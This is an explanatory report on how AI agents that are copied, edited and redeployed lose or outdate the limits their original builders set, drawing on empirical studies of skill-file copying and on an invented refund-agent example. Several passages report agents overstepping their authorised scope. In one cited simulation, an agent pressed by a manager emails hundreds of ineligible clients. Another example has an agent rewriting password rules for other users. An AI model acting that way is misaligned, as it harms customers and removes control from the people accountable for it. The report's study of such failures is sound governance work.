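# Intent drift in AI agents that are copied, modified and redeployed

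## What is intent drift, and which parts of an agent can cause it?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending money. A team can copy an agent that another team built, change some of its instructions, connect it to other systems and give it a somewhat different job. Somebody approved the original agent for a purpose and set limits on how it could pursue it. Intent drift occurs when later versions of the agent increasingly depart from that purpose or those limits without anyone with authority having decided that they should.

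A constraint is a single limit, such as "ask before sending money". Some constraints are sentences in a prompt and others are checks in code, and copying the agent affects the two kinds differently.

### The parts of an agent, and what copying does to them

The model supplies the capability but keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, locates the agent in the loop around the model. In this loop, the model proposes a step, other components carry it out, and the result becomes part of the next input. The harness consists of the instructions, tools and checks around the model that run this loop. At each step, it selects what the model sees and enforces the agent's permissions.

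An agent's configuration consists of the model, the text it is given, the tools it can call, the permissions that determine which calls go through, and the checks that run outside the model. The text comes from several sources. The system prompt holds standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold standing instructions for coding agents, which read them from the project's folder. A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads only for a certain kind of task. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. An example of an outside check is a hook, which can be a script that runs before a tool call and blocks it.

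Some causes of drift are easy to overlook, such as the descriptions of an agent's tools. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that the model reads a short description of each tool before choosing one, so editing that description changes the agent's conduct without touching any code. They also distinguish the model's alignment from the authority its deployment gives it, so a well-behaved model can still have more authority than anyone intended.

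Forking an agent means making a copy that its new owner then changes independently. The term comes from software hosting. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a fork, or "downstream" copy, starts as a copy of an "upstream" repository but has its own settings, and GitHub's *Forks* page adds that public forks do not inherit the upstream permission structure. Forking an agent that is stored in files therefore copies its text but mostly not its access rights. Commercial platforms differ in what they copy. When a team exports an agent from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the export includes the main instructions, but Microsoft warns that it leaves out comments, that some knowledge sources may be missing, and that the new owner must set up user authentication again. Memory may not be copied either. The notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes for itself stay on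 one machine.

Reconfiguring an agent means changing any of these parts, and a change to one can disturb another. According to Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the manual for its hosted agents, a team can restrict an agent's model to running only in the United States. That restriction is part of the model setting, and an update replaces the whole setting, so a team that upgrades the model without repeating the restriction removes it. A new tools list also replaces the old one entirely. The standard set of tools allows every call by default, so a team that had configured a stricter policy but left it out of the new list would go back to allowing every call.

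Finally, redeploying an agent can change its surroundings without changing any of its files. Some harnesses can run several sub-agents at once, while others work only step by step. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving skills between systems, notes that such differences decide whether an agent can carry out a skill's instructions at all. A new model has similar effects. Anthropic's engineers had built resets into a harness to work around one model's habit. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the habit, so the resets only added overhead. That was harmless, but it shows that a part can lose its function without anyone editing it.

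### An exact definition, and its rivals

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) defines intent drift formally. An "Intent Profile", P, is compiled from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. It lists the agent's mission, the tasks, tools and data it is allowed, and what it must not do. For each action a in its context h, a function C(a, h, P) equals 1 if the action fits the profile and 0 if not. A run shows intent drift if C equals 0 at any step.

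On this definition a malicious request is not drift if the agent refuses it. Nor do permissions settle the matter, because an agent can use a tool it is allowed to use for something outside its purpose. Such cases are hard to spot without a written purpose. When Copty and colleagues had a classifier sort requests to 35 agents, its score for recognising harmless but out-of-scope requests was 8% with the agent's raw context and 76% with the profile. (The score, F1, combines how many such requests the classifier caught with how often it was right.)

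The formula doesn't specify which profile to use for a copied agent. If a team derives P from the fork's current configuration, P will also lack any constraint that somebody deleted, and the fork will pass unless company policy repeats the rule. The team has to compare the fork with the profile approved upstream, plus any changes that someone with authority has made since.

This distinguishes intent drift from three related problems. The first is the loss of accuracy that a model suffers when the data change, as when a fraud detector trained on last year's purchases misses new kinds of fraud. This can happen without any limit failing. The second is goal drift, which arises while one agent works, with no edit to its configuration. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.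 The third is agent drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a similar decline over hundreds of interactions, though only in simulation.

A third related concept is also called "intent drift". Dhivya Balasubramanian, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, uses the term for security controls that remain in use after the reasons for them no longer hold. Her example is the 2022 break-in at Uber. The attacker had a contractor's password and sent login prompts to the contractor's phone until the contractor, worn out, approved one. The control worked as designed, but the assumption behind it no longer held. This kind of drift is a mismatch between a control and current threats, and it can happen without anybody copying or editing anything. In a forked agent, by contrast, a limit may be missing even though the reason for it still holds.

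The term has no settled meaning, and other sources use it differently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use it for cases where parts of a request that the user has withdrawn still influence the agent's answer. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* uses it for a long dialogue that gradually diverges from what the user wanted. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, uses it for a mismatch between the purpose an agent declares and the one it pursues. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, uses it for an agent that widens its authorised scope when a manager presses for results. In the trade press, CX Network's *How to identify, tackle and avoid intent drift in AI* uses it for the accuracy of outputs. Most of these definitions concern a single agent at work, and findings based on them do not automatically hold for copies.

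### Three ways a constraint fails downstream

A constraint can fail because somebody removes it, or because it goes out of date when a correction made upstream never reaches the copy. It can also stay in the text but no longer govern what the agent does.

Someone who only wants to change an agent's tone can accidentally remove safeguards. Claude Code lets users write an "output style", a file that changes the agent's manner. By default, a custom style replaces the built-in one, and Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) notes that this also removes the standard instructions on security concerns and on running tests before calling work complete.

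Leaving one sentence out of a system prompt can make an agent more likely to exceed its intended scope. Voroshilov simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent sent quarterly updates to clients, while a manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients. When the system prompt stated who was eligible, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs (the abstract reports 2, which is the figure for three messages). When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it wrote to 220 people when only 14 were eligible. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the study covered one invented firm and mainly one model. But the model, data and pressure were the same in both conditions, and the difference is large.

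A copied agent's constraints go out of date when the original is updated and the copy has no link back to it. If a user copies an agent from the simple version of Copilot Studio into the full one, the copy is independent, and later updates to the original do not appear in it (Topedia, *Copy Copilot Studio Lite agents to the full Copilot Studio experience*, 2026). Constraints can also go out of date without any copying. On Anthropic's platform, an agent that hands work to a second agent keeps using the version of that agent fixed in its own settings. If the second agent's owner tightens a rule, the first agent keeps calling the version with the looser rule until somebody updates the reference.

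A constraint that has no effect is hardest to notice when it is still in the file, because a reviewer who opens the file will find it there. For example, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md file. According to Anthropic, a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one for this purpose, so if a developer adds one for personal notes, the agent stops reading the shared AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions, even though the shared file is unchanged.

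Even when a model reads its instructions, it may not follow them. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends using hooks or permissions to prevent things that must never happen, because the model can fail to follow a written rule under pressure or in a long session. In all 15 of Voroshilov's runs, the agent made at least one search that ignored one of the eligibility rules in its prompt, though it usually stopped before writing to anyone.

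### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented. A retailer's payments team builds an agent to settle refund requests from the retailer's online shop. The operations director approves it with four constraints:

1. Ask a supervisor before using the single-refund tool for more than $200 (system prompt).
2. Use a customer's messages and order history only for the refund at hand (system prompt).
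3. Hold the refund if the account shows any of the listed signs of takeover by a thief (skill).
4. Pay only to the card that paid for the order (code in the payment service).

The gift-shop team copies the agent and shortens its long prompt. They cut the line that limits how the agent may use messages and order history, because it doesn't affect how to process a refund. Nobody has decided to allow other uses of the data. But with that constraint removed, the agent's instructions no longer prohibit using the data when a colleague later asks which unhappy customers might respond to a discount.

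The marketplace team copies the gift shop's version and freezes the fraud skill at its current release, a sound engineering choice that keeps the agent from changing between tests. Two months later, thieves start changing the e-mail address on an account and claiming a refund the same day. The payments team adds this sign to the original skill, but the marketplace copy never gets the update. Its takeover constraint still catches everything it used to catch, but it is now out of date.

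The subscriptions team copies the marketplace version. A billing error has left the team with 3,000 claims, so it replaces the single-refund tool with one that pays a whole file of refunds at once. The rule about supervisors is still in the prompt, but it applies only to the tool that was removed, so a $900 refund goes out in a batch without approval. A capable model might see the point of the rule and ask anyway, but the director did not sign off on leaving approval to the model's guess.

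The card rule still applies in all three copies because it is part of the payment service, which every version calls. A team would lose this rule too if it connected the agent to a different service.

The failures also accumulate. The subscriptions agent lacks the data rule and has the old fraud list. If its team compared it only with the marketplace version, they would see one change, the new tool. Each of the three changes was reasonable, and a reviewer would probably have approved any of them.

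### Whose intent counts

At least four parties have intentions for a copied agent: the company that trained the model, the team that built the agent, the team that adopted it, and the person using it. Existing schemes rank some of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules for how the company's models should behave, which neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Copty and colleagues put organisational policy above the agent's role, and the role above the developer's configuration. In their ranking, a lower level may fill gaps but cannot permit what a higher one forbids. They leave out the user's request because it is what is being judged.

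Neither scheme has a level for the team that built the original agent. Once a fork passes from one company to another, the new company sets the top-level policy. The original builder's limits remain only as text in the configuration, at the lowest of the three levels.

A deliberate, authorised change of purpose is therefore not drift. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a shift in an agent's objective as a violation when it happens without explicit approval from an authenticated source. In one of its examples, a support agent is investigating a failed login. Looking up account flags legitimately widens the task, but rewriting the password rules for other users is a new objective that nobody authorised. The same principle can apply to copies. If the head of subscriptions reads the $200 rule and raises the limit to $500, the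 agent has not drifted, even if the payments team disagrees. But the approval has to cover the specific change. A manager who approves the gift-shop agent without knowing that the data rule existed has not approved the rule's removal.

A more basic objection is that the original builder's intent deserves no special standing. Free software rests on roughly this idea. In the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the freedom to run a program means that "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose", and the user need not tell the developer. A builder may have been overcautious, or may have written limits for a business unlike the adopter's. On this view, a fork that drops those limits is a different program.

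For many limits the objection seems right. The $200 threshold protects the retailer's own money, and whoever is responsible for that money can change it. But the data rule and the takeover check protect customers who had no say in the fork, and the duty to protect them doesn't depend on the builder's wishes. In Voroshilov's simulation, the law on marketing consent applied whether or not anyone had written it into the prompt, and about 94% of the people reached in the worst run had given no demonstrable consent. OpenAI (2025) makes a comparable exception in the Model Spec, under which the model should obey developers and users except where an instruction falls into categories that require refusal or a safer answer. So an adopting team may overrule the builder, but it still has duties to other people after deleting the sentence that mentioned them. That sentence may also have been the team's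 only notice of those duties.

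## How do agent components spread between teams, and do corrections reach the copies?

In the refund example, the payments team added a new sign of account takeover to its fraud skill, and the marketplace team's copy never received it. How common that is depends on how teams get components from each other. Programmers mostly install software libraries through a package manager, a tool that records each library's name and version in the project. Other tools can use that record to warn developers when a new release fixes a fault. Skills mostly spread by people copying folders they find useful, which leaves no such record.

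### How much copying there is

For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Of these files, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another. The true number must be higher, because the collection excludes private repositories, and GitHub's code search includes a fork only if it has more stars (bookmarks from users) than its parent.

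Edited copies are harder to find. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, looked for them among 137,470 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. Their program separately compares the headers, prose instructions and code of two skills. A statistical model, fitted on 300 labelled pairs, then converts the similarities into a probability that the two are versions of the same skill. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, but 66.8% matched at least one other skill. Of the matched pairs, 95.3% had different authors.

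The 66.8% figure is rough. A looser threshold raises it to 89.0%, but 66.8% could itself be too high because some matches may be false. The program scored about 5 billion pairs and matched 1.06 million, or about one in 4,700. A test set with 150 non-matching pairs is too small to establish whether false matches are rare enough for a search of that size. Zhu and colleagues also point out that two similar skills may have been written independently.

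Without a record of origin, resemblance may be the only way to find the relatives of a faulty skill. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing security-relevant code, such as commands that open a remote connection to a machine, and found 6,376 related skills. Only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same kind of code, so someone would still have to inspect each related skill.

### Rebuilding who copied from whom

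Similarity between two skill files doesn't show which was copied from the other, so it can't show which way a correction would travel. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) uses dates to recover that direction. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, stores every saved change (a "commit") with its date. Seddik collected the history of every skill file in the GitSkills collection and built a dated network of 2,193,119 adoptions, each of which is a repository acquiring a skill. The network leaves out formal GitHub forks, so it describes the copying of files between separate projects.

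To link copies to sources, Seddik first grouped versions of a skill that were connected by edits into one "lineage". Seddik then looked at commits that added at least ten skill files at once. If a single earlier adopter already held at least half of the commit's lineages that existed elsewhere, Seddik treated that adopter as the source. For example, if a commit adds 40 skills and 30 of them already existed elsewhere, a repository that already held 15 of those 30 counts as the source. Smaller additions count as individual adoptions without a source.

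Most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. Among the rest, teams copy whole catalogues far more often than single skills, and a few repositories are the source of almost all copies. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. A team that adds dozens of skills in one commit has probably not read each one's limits and may not know which ones it needs to keep up to date.

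### How many copies follow a change

Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Some groups of repositories held exactly the same version of a skill in a given week. When any copy in such a group changed, all the copies moved to the same new version in 11.1% of cases.

Ownership made a large difference. If one owner held all the copies, the odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times as high, after controlling for the size of the group, the platform and the content. (Odds are not probabilities. If the chance were 10% with several owners, odds 3.32 times as high would make it 27% with one.)

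Neither percentage measures corrections specifically. The 11.1% comes from a strict test, which fails if a single repository lags behind or if one adopter makes a local adjustment that nobody else was supposed to receive. The 20.9% covers edits of every kind, including wording changes that a team loses nothing by missing. But with plain copying, a new safety limit spreads no more reliably than a wording change, so somebody would have to notice the limit or announce it.

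The method is weakest at identifying the source of a copied skill. Seddik checked it on 1,534 folders where an installation tool had recorded the skill's origin. Of the reconstructed dates, 94.6% fell within seven days of the recorded date, and in 99.1% of cases the recorded source had held the skill earlier. But the method picked that source in only 26.7% of cases, because it selects whichever earlier adopter held most of the same skills, usually a catalogue.

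The 20.9% figure therefore measures whether copies keep up with a likely distributor, which may not be the repository they came from. It could be too high or too low, because a copy might follow its real source while the catalogue changes separately, or the copy and the catalogue might both follow a third repository and only seem to be linked. The 11.1% figure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying a source. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found that adopters rarely resynchronise with the original.

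Seddik also found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands on the user's machine more often than they lost it. The difference came from copies that switched to another version of the skill, while the new owners' own edits added and removed capabilities about equally often. A team can therefore give its agent new capabilities just by taking somebody else's update.

### Corrections over several generations

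Suppose a second team copies the payments team's skill, a third team copies the second team's version, and the payments team then corrects the original. If each step passes on the correction with probability 0.209, and the steps are independent, the third team receives it with probability 0.209 × 0.209, or about 4.4%. For a fourth team that copied from the third, the probability is about 0.9%.

The steps are probably not independent, though. If 20.9% of teams ran a script that always fetched updates, the other teams never updated, and each kind of team copied only from its own kind, the average for a single step would still be 20.9%, but 20.9% of second-generation copies would get the correction too. Real chains probably have some of this clustering, since copies under one owner tend to change together. The third team might also get the correction directly from the original, and news of a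 serious fault might reach every team at once.

The probability could also be lower than 4.4%, because the 20.9% is an average over all copies, and Seddik found that almost no change reached every copy in a group with several owners. If the second step crosses from one company to another, its probability may be well below the average. The 4.4% shows how quickly the chance of receiving a correction can fall from one copy to the next, but I would not use it as an estimate for any particular chain.

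### Is copied code any better?

Programmers have copied code files between projects for decades. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) traces 17,314 commits that copied a file with a known security hole, and reports that between 47% and 84% of these copies adopted the fix. The lower figure counts only projects where the exact corrected file later appeared, so it misses repairs made by hand. The higher figure counts every project that later changed the vulnerable file, even if the change was unrelated to the hole.

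Seddik compares this range with the 20.9% for skills. The comparison probably makes skills look worse than they are, because security fixes are the changes people have most reason to adopt, while the figure for skills includes trivial edits. Some skill copies that look abandoned may also still catch up. The skill format was only about nine months old when Destefanis and colleagues collected their files, whereas the median delay was 640 days where He and colleagues could see both the original fix and a later change in the copy.

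Even in code, a known security flaw can go unfixed for years because a record is missing. The Point Cloud Library, a package for processing 3D data, contained code copied from the compression library zlib. A flaw in that code went unfixed for nearly nine years because the copy had no version entry that a scanner could match to the public warning. In a broader sample of 690,500 copying events, He and colleagues found that 4.3% had a recorded origin and 2.0% had a recorded version.

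### References instead of copies

Seddik concludes that platforms should distribute skills as versioned references. A reference records where a component comes from and which version the team uses, so software can check the source for a newer version.

GitHub's command-line tool now offers a compromise between referencing a skill and copying it. It copies the files and records the source repository, the version and a fingerprint of the folder's contents in the skill's header. This record stays with the skill when somebody moves or copies it again (GitHub, 2026). Anyone can edit the header, so the record is weaker evidence than a signed one.

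According to its manual, GitHub's *gh skill update* finds updates by comparing a skill's stored fingerprint with the source. If a team has "pinned" a skill to one version, the tool skips it and displays a notice. If somebody copied a skill by hand, the tool prompts the user for its source, and it can't check for updates if the team no longer remembers where the skill came from.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a live link with no pinning in *@skills*. (Several of them work for SylphAI, whose coding agent uses the protocol.) Each time an agent uses a linked skill, their software checks the source and fetches the current text if it has changed. A team that wants its own version can save a copy, which cuts the link. The researchers argue that many skills explain a service that its provider keeps changing, so freezing the text offers "only the appearance of safety".

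That is a good argument for a skill that explains how to call a payment company's software, but a much weaker one for limits. A rule to ask a supervisor before refunding more than $200 doesn't become wrong when the payment software changes. If the provider of a live skill deletes such a rule, the update causes intent drift, because every agent that uses the skill loses the rule at its next run without anyone in the adopting teams having approved the change.

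How often is a new version worse? Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, offer some evidence. They took 876 commits whose purpose was to make a skill more secure and ran two security scanners on the versions before and after:

| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | No change | More serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

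Edits meant to improve security raised the number of serious scanner findings almost as often as they lowered it. This count is a crude measure of risk, and a scanner may not register a useful new sentence such as "ask before deleting files". Still, this result and Seddik's result about command execution are a reason to review an update before accepting it.

Checking for changes takes time. In the sample that Huang and colleagues studied, 83.1% of edits to a skill came within a week of the previous one, although most skills had fewer than five edits in total. Teams may also ignore the notices. An earlier study of ordinary libraries, cited by He and colleagues, found that 81.5% of systems had still not updated dependencies with known security holes, even though projects do record their dependencies on such libraries.

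References can also break. Zhu and colleagues tried to download the 196,134 skills listed on the marketplace but could get only 79.3%, because the owners of the rest had deleted their repositories or made them private. A team with a local copy of a missing skill could still have used it.

For limits, a pinned reference with a local copy seems the best of these options. The copy keeps working if the source disappears, and the team can learn about a correction and review it before accepting it. This only works if someone has the job of reading the notices, and nobody on the marketplace team in the refund example did.

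### Checking the source before a skill spreads

If corrections rarely reach existing copies, it may be more useful to inspect skills before others copy them. Seddik tested this on past data, using a statistical model to predict which repositories teams would copy from. The model was fitted only to data from before 1 April 2026, and its predictions were based on how many skills a repository holds, how often others have copied from it, its stars and its age. Seddik then supposed that an auditor had removed every high-risk skill from the 100 repositories the model ranked highest, and counted how many later adoptions would not have happened. A skill counted as high-risk if it included executable files, approved tools in advance or told the agent to do something risky.

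The audit would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for auditing the 100 repositories with the most stars. The strategies ranked in the same order when Seddik moved the cut-off date a month earlier or later.

However, nobody actually removed anything, and a team that couldn't find a skill in one place might have copied it from another. The label also marks what a skill can do, and many skills run commands for legitimate purposes. Even choosing the best 100 repositories in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. The low success rate at naming the recorded source matters less here than for the 20.9% figure, because an auditor needs to know who distributes skills, not who wrote them.

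### Inside companies

All these rates are for skills in public repositories, which seem to be the only places where such rates have been measured. There appears to be no comparable network for system prompts, tool settings or complete agents, which companies mostly keep private.

Companies' published accounts describe how they distribute skills. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports on Yahoo, which has about 2,000 engineers. The company put 87 skills into one plugin, reviewed every change and delivered the plugin to its engineers' coding assistants by default. The team merged 68 sets of changes in 57 days. A correction has to be made only once to reach everyone who uses the plugin. An engineer who copies a skill out of the plugin and edits it would have to correct that copy separately, so it would be useful to know how many such copies exist.

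*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes SkillHub, a hosted service designed to pass improvements in a shared skill on to all the agents and products that rely on it. The paper doesn't report a measured rate for how often the improvements reach them.

Seddik's result about single owners gives some reason to expect that corrections are more likely to reach copies inside a company than copies made by strangers on GitHub. But a company with many teams may behave more like many owners, and its software may cut the link between a copy and its original, as Copilot Studio does when somebody copies an agent from the simple version into the full one.

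## What do people change in a copied agent, and do they loosen its limits?

The gift-shop team in the refund example removed a safeguard while shortening a prompt. If most adopters did the same, copied agents would lose their limits within a few generations. But two July 2026 studies of copied skills found that most copies changed little or not at all. When people did edit, they added strict rules more often than they relaxed them, though that result depends heavily on forks of one popular collection.

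### Most copies stay nearly as they were

Gao and colleagues took skills from ordinary project repositories on GitHub and looked for their sources on skills.sh, a public registry. They matched skills by name and then by text overlap. Excluding skills unrelated to software engineering, they found 2,462 copies with a source. Three quarters of these (1,841) were near-verbatim when adopted, and 53% of all the copies never changed afterward.

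A near-verbatim copy can still lack one of the original's limits. Gao and colleagues measured similarity as twice the number of characters that two texts share in the same order, divided by their combined length, and counted anything above 0.99 as near-verbatim. Suppose the refund agent's instructions are 6,000 characters long and a team deletes one 71-character rule, "Ask a supervisor before using the single-refund tool for more than $200". The score is then 2 × 5,929 / (6,000 + 5,929), or 0.994, still above the threshold. Most of the 1,841 may well be exact copies, but we can't tell from the score whether a copy kept a particular sentence.

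Of the copies that never changed, 40.2% had fallen behind a source that did. In another 689 cases both the copy and its source had changed, and 62.3% of these copies had diverged instead of adopting the source's update. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a copy that adopted the update but kept a long passage of its own would also fall below the 0.99 threshold.

### What people change in forks

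Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, started with 67,264 public forks of six popular skill repositories. About nine in ten had no activity after their first five minutes. For the rest, the researchers compared every branch (a parallel version of the files) with the original. They discarded changes that several forks shared or had taken from upstream, and kept 1,126 cases in which somebody had edited an existing skill.

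A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled each case with one or more of 46 kinds of change. Two of the researchers then checked a sample, part of which was chosen at random. In that part, they judged 95.9% of the model's labels correct, and the model had applied 83.9% of the labels it should have.

| Change | Share of cases | Adjusted share | Source repositories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the skill's header | 18.2% | 19.6% | 5 of 6 |
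| Adding a step | 17.8% | 12.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Adding a hard constraint | 14.6% | 10.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Moving the skill to another agent or tool | 11.5% | 8.6% | 4 of 6 |
| Relaxing or removing a constraint | 9.2% | 6.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Adding a safety guardrail | 1.9% | 1.8% | 4 of 6 |

The adjusted share reduces the influence of repositories with many cases. It weights each repository by the square root of its case count, so one with four times as many cases gets only twice the weight.

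People added hard constraints, meaning rules that require or forbid something, about 1.6 times as often as they relaxed constraints, or 1.7 times after the adjustment. One case can include both. But very little of this tightening seems to be about safety. Wu and colleagues told the model to prefer the most specific label, so a new safety rule should normally be labeled a guardrail, and there were only about 21 of those.

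The comparison also misses some tightening and some loosening. New requirements to ask the user for confirmation have their own label, and the paper gives no rate for it, so total tightening is probably higher than 14.6%. Removing a step also has its own label, even if the step was a review. Wu and colleagues excluded deletions of whole skills, so a fork that dropped a code-review skill would not count as looser.

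### Almost all the relaxed limits come from one collection

*Superpowers*, a collection of skills by Jesse Vincent and colleagues at Prime Radiant, was the source of 694 of the 1,126 cases (61.6%). The square-root adjustment only partly corrects for this, since Superpowers still gets about 40% of the weight.

Judging by the published percentages, nearly all the relaxed constraints came from forks of Superpowers. Constraints were relaxed in 104 of the 1,126 cases (9.2%). If all 104 came from Superpowers forks, the adjusted share would be 104/694 × 0.398, or 6.0%, but the published figure is 6.3%. A case from a smaller repository raises the adjusted share by more than a Superpowers case does, so at most seven of the 104 came from the other five repositories. About 14% of the Superpowers cases therefore relaxed a constraint, compared with under 2% of the cases from the other five. By the same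 calculation, about nine in ten of the added constraints also came from Superpowers forks.

So the study's evidence on limits comes mostly from edits to Superpowers, which has many strict rules. The agent has to write a failing test before it writes any code, and one skill deletes code written before its test. The README, the repository's introductory page, calls these "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions". Most of the rules protect the quality of the code rather than people outside the project, and a programmer with a small project may have good reason to relax them.

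Wu and colleagues don't print an example of a relaxed constraint, but one is easy to find among the public forks. The GitHub user kyrosle, in a fork also called *Superpowers*, made test-first development optional and removed the requirement to work in a "worktree", a separate working copy that keeps unfinished changes away from the main one. Once the agent has written a plan, it now starts work without asking the user to choose a method. When the original project added a rule that the agent must get explicit consent before working on the main branch, kyrosle left the rule out. According to the README, the fork "intentionally omits these restrictions for a simpler workflow".

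The fork's owner made these decisions openly, so they aren't intent drift in the owner's own projects. But someone who copies only the skill folders won't get the README that lists them. The README is also inconsistent with the change, because further down it still contains the instruction "Write tests first, always".

Other people have tightened the same collection. *Superpowers (Hardened)* adds stricter checks on hooks and file paths, and limits the scope and data handling of the subagents that review work. A count of forks treats kyrosle's version and this one equally, even if one has many more users.

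### Do edited copies gain risky content?

Wu and colleagues also searched the added lines for text that might matter for security and found some in 209 cases (18.6%). The most common matches were references to sensitive files such as stored credentials (13.2% of all cases), followed by requests to outside networks (5.9%). Most of the matching lines (73.1%) were in the skill's instructions or documentation, where a reviewer who checks only code wouldn't look.

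The 18.6% measures how much text needs review, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their search patterns were written for program code and don't distinguish instructions from prohibitions, so "never read the password file" could match as easily as "read the password file".

Seddik compared adapted skills with the exact versions people had copied and found that most of the security-sensitive lines they added replaced content of the same kind, which is another reason for caution. For example, a team that replaces one web address with another adds a line that counts as security-sensitive, but its agent could already contact the network. The gains in command execution described earlier did not come from such replacements.

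### What commit messages leave out

A looser limit is drift if no one with authority decided to loosen it. The first place to look for such a decision is the commit message, the note a developer writes when saving a change. Wu and colleagues compared the messages in 277 cases with the edits.

In 84.5% of the cases, the message mentioned at least one of the changes, but on average the messages covered only 63.4% of them. The messages could also mislead readers, since 59.8% of the kinds of change that readers inferred from them had no match in the edited skill.

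All but 9.0% of the messages gave a reason for the change. Some 76.2% stated an aim, such as supporting another platform, 45.1% described a problem the developer wanted to fix, and only 21.7% mentioned a requirement, such as a dependency on another system. The stated aims mostly repeated what the change did. They were also spread almost evenly across the kinds of change, so a reader couldn't use them to tell which kind had been made.

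This makes changes harder to review. The gift-shop team could have written an accurate message, such as "shorten prompt to make it easier to read", that wouldn't show that the team had removed a data rule or that nobody had considered whether to remove it. A reviewer has to compare the two versions of the prompt and then ask someone who was there.

### Rules for asking and for handling failure rarely change

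Gao and colleagues coded the edits to 444 changed skills by hand and found 586 additions and 221 removals, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Only 188 of the skills were copies with a known source, which the researchers compared with the original at the time of adoption. The projects had apparently written the other 256 themselves, and for these the researchers compared the first version with the latest. Adopters removed text from the copies almost as often as they added it, with 1.1 additions per removal, compared with 6.1 in the projects' own skills. The overall ratio therefore mainly reflects how a project's own skills grow.

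Projects edited hard constraints in 27.8% of their own skills, mostly by adding prohibitions. One project, for example, forbade its agent to write to a memory store through raw shell commands. Among the adapted copies, 16.5% had such edits, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many tightened a rule and how many loosened one. Their study therefore doesn't independently confirm that adopters tighten limits more often than they loosen them.

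Adopters rarely changed the agent's rules for dealing with the user, handling failures or monitoring a running task. Rules for dealing with the user, such as asking for confirmation before merging code or deleting a branch, changed in only three of the 188 adapted copies (1.6%). Rules for handling failures changed in 5.9% of copies, and rules for monitoring a running task in 0.5%.

One possible explanation is that many skills have no such rules to change. Huang and colleagues found instructions for recovering from failure in only 49.6% of skills, and steps for checking results in only 35.2%. But this doesn't explain the figure for user interaction, because Gao and colleagues found rules of that kind in 63% of a separate sample of 180 skills. Even allowing for differences between the samples, adopters must have left most of those rules unchanged.

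Meanwhile, people often rewrite the text around these rules. They changed the description of what the skill is for and when to use it in 38.8% of the adapted copies, and the instructions for using tools in 30.3%. These percentages make it plausible that teams change the tools and keep a rule that no longer fits them, as the subscriptions team did with its batch refunds, more often than they decide to delete a rule. But the percentages don't measure how often teams keep such outdated rules.

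An edit can change the context in which an agent's old rules apply without changing the rules themselves. Zhu and colleagues describe a spreadsheet skill whose new owner added about 2,700 characters and left the original 10,600-character workflow unchanged. The addition included an instruction to load another of the owner's skill files first. Anyone checking for the original text would have found all of it, even though the agent now worked with information the original author didn't know about.

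Leaving a rule unchanged is often the right choice, since a rule like "Ask before deleting a branch" makes sense in almost any software project. A rule that names a tool, an amount of money or a particular supervisor is more likely to fail in a new setting. Neither study tested whether the unchanged rules still worked.

### Licences and authors' names disappear

Adopters often delete data about a skill's origin and distribution, typically the licence and the author's name. Gao and colleagues found edits to such data in 17.6% of the adapted copies, compared with 5.9% of the projects' own skills.

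Only a quarter of all copies had changed enough to enter this part of the study, so 17.6% of them amounts to about 4% of all copies. The true share is probably higher, because the similarity score covers the body of a skill and not its header, where the licence and author usually appear. A copy that had lost only those lines would still have counted as near-verbatim. Many skills also had no licence to remove, since only 16.1% of those on the registry declared one in their header.

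Deleting these lines can be a legal problem. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) explain in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* that permissive licences, the least restrictive kind, usually still require attribution. In their study of copied open-source files, 39.4% of the pairs of source and copying projects carried a risk of breaking a licence. Tools that read a project's declared dependencies would have found only 2.43% of the copying.

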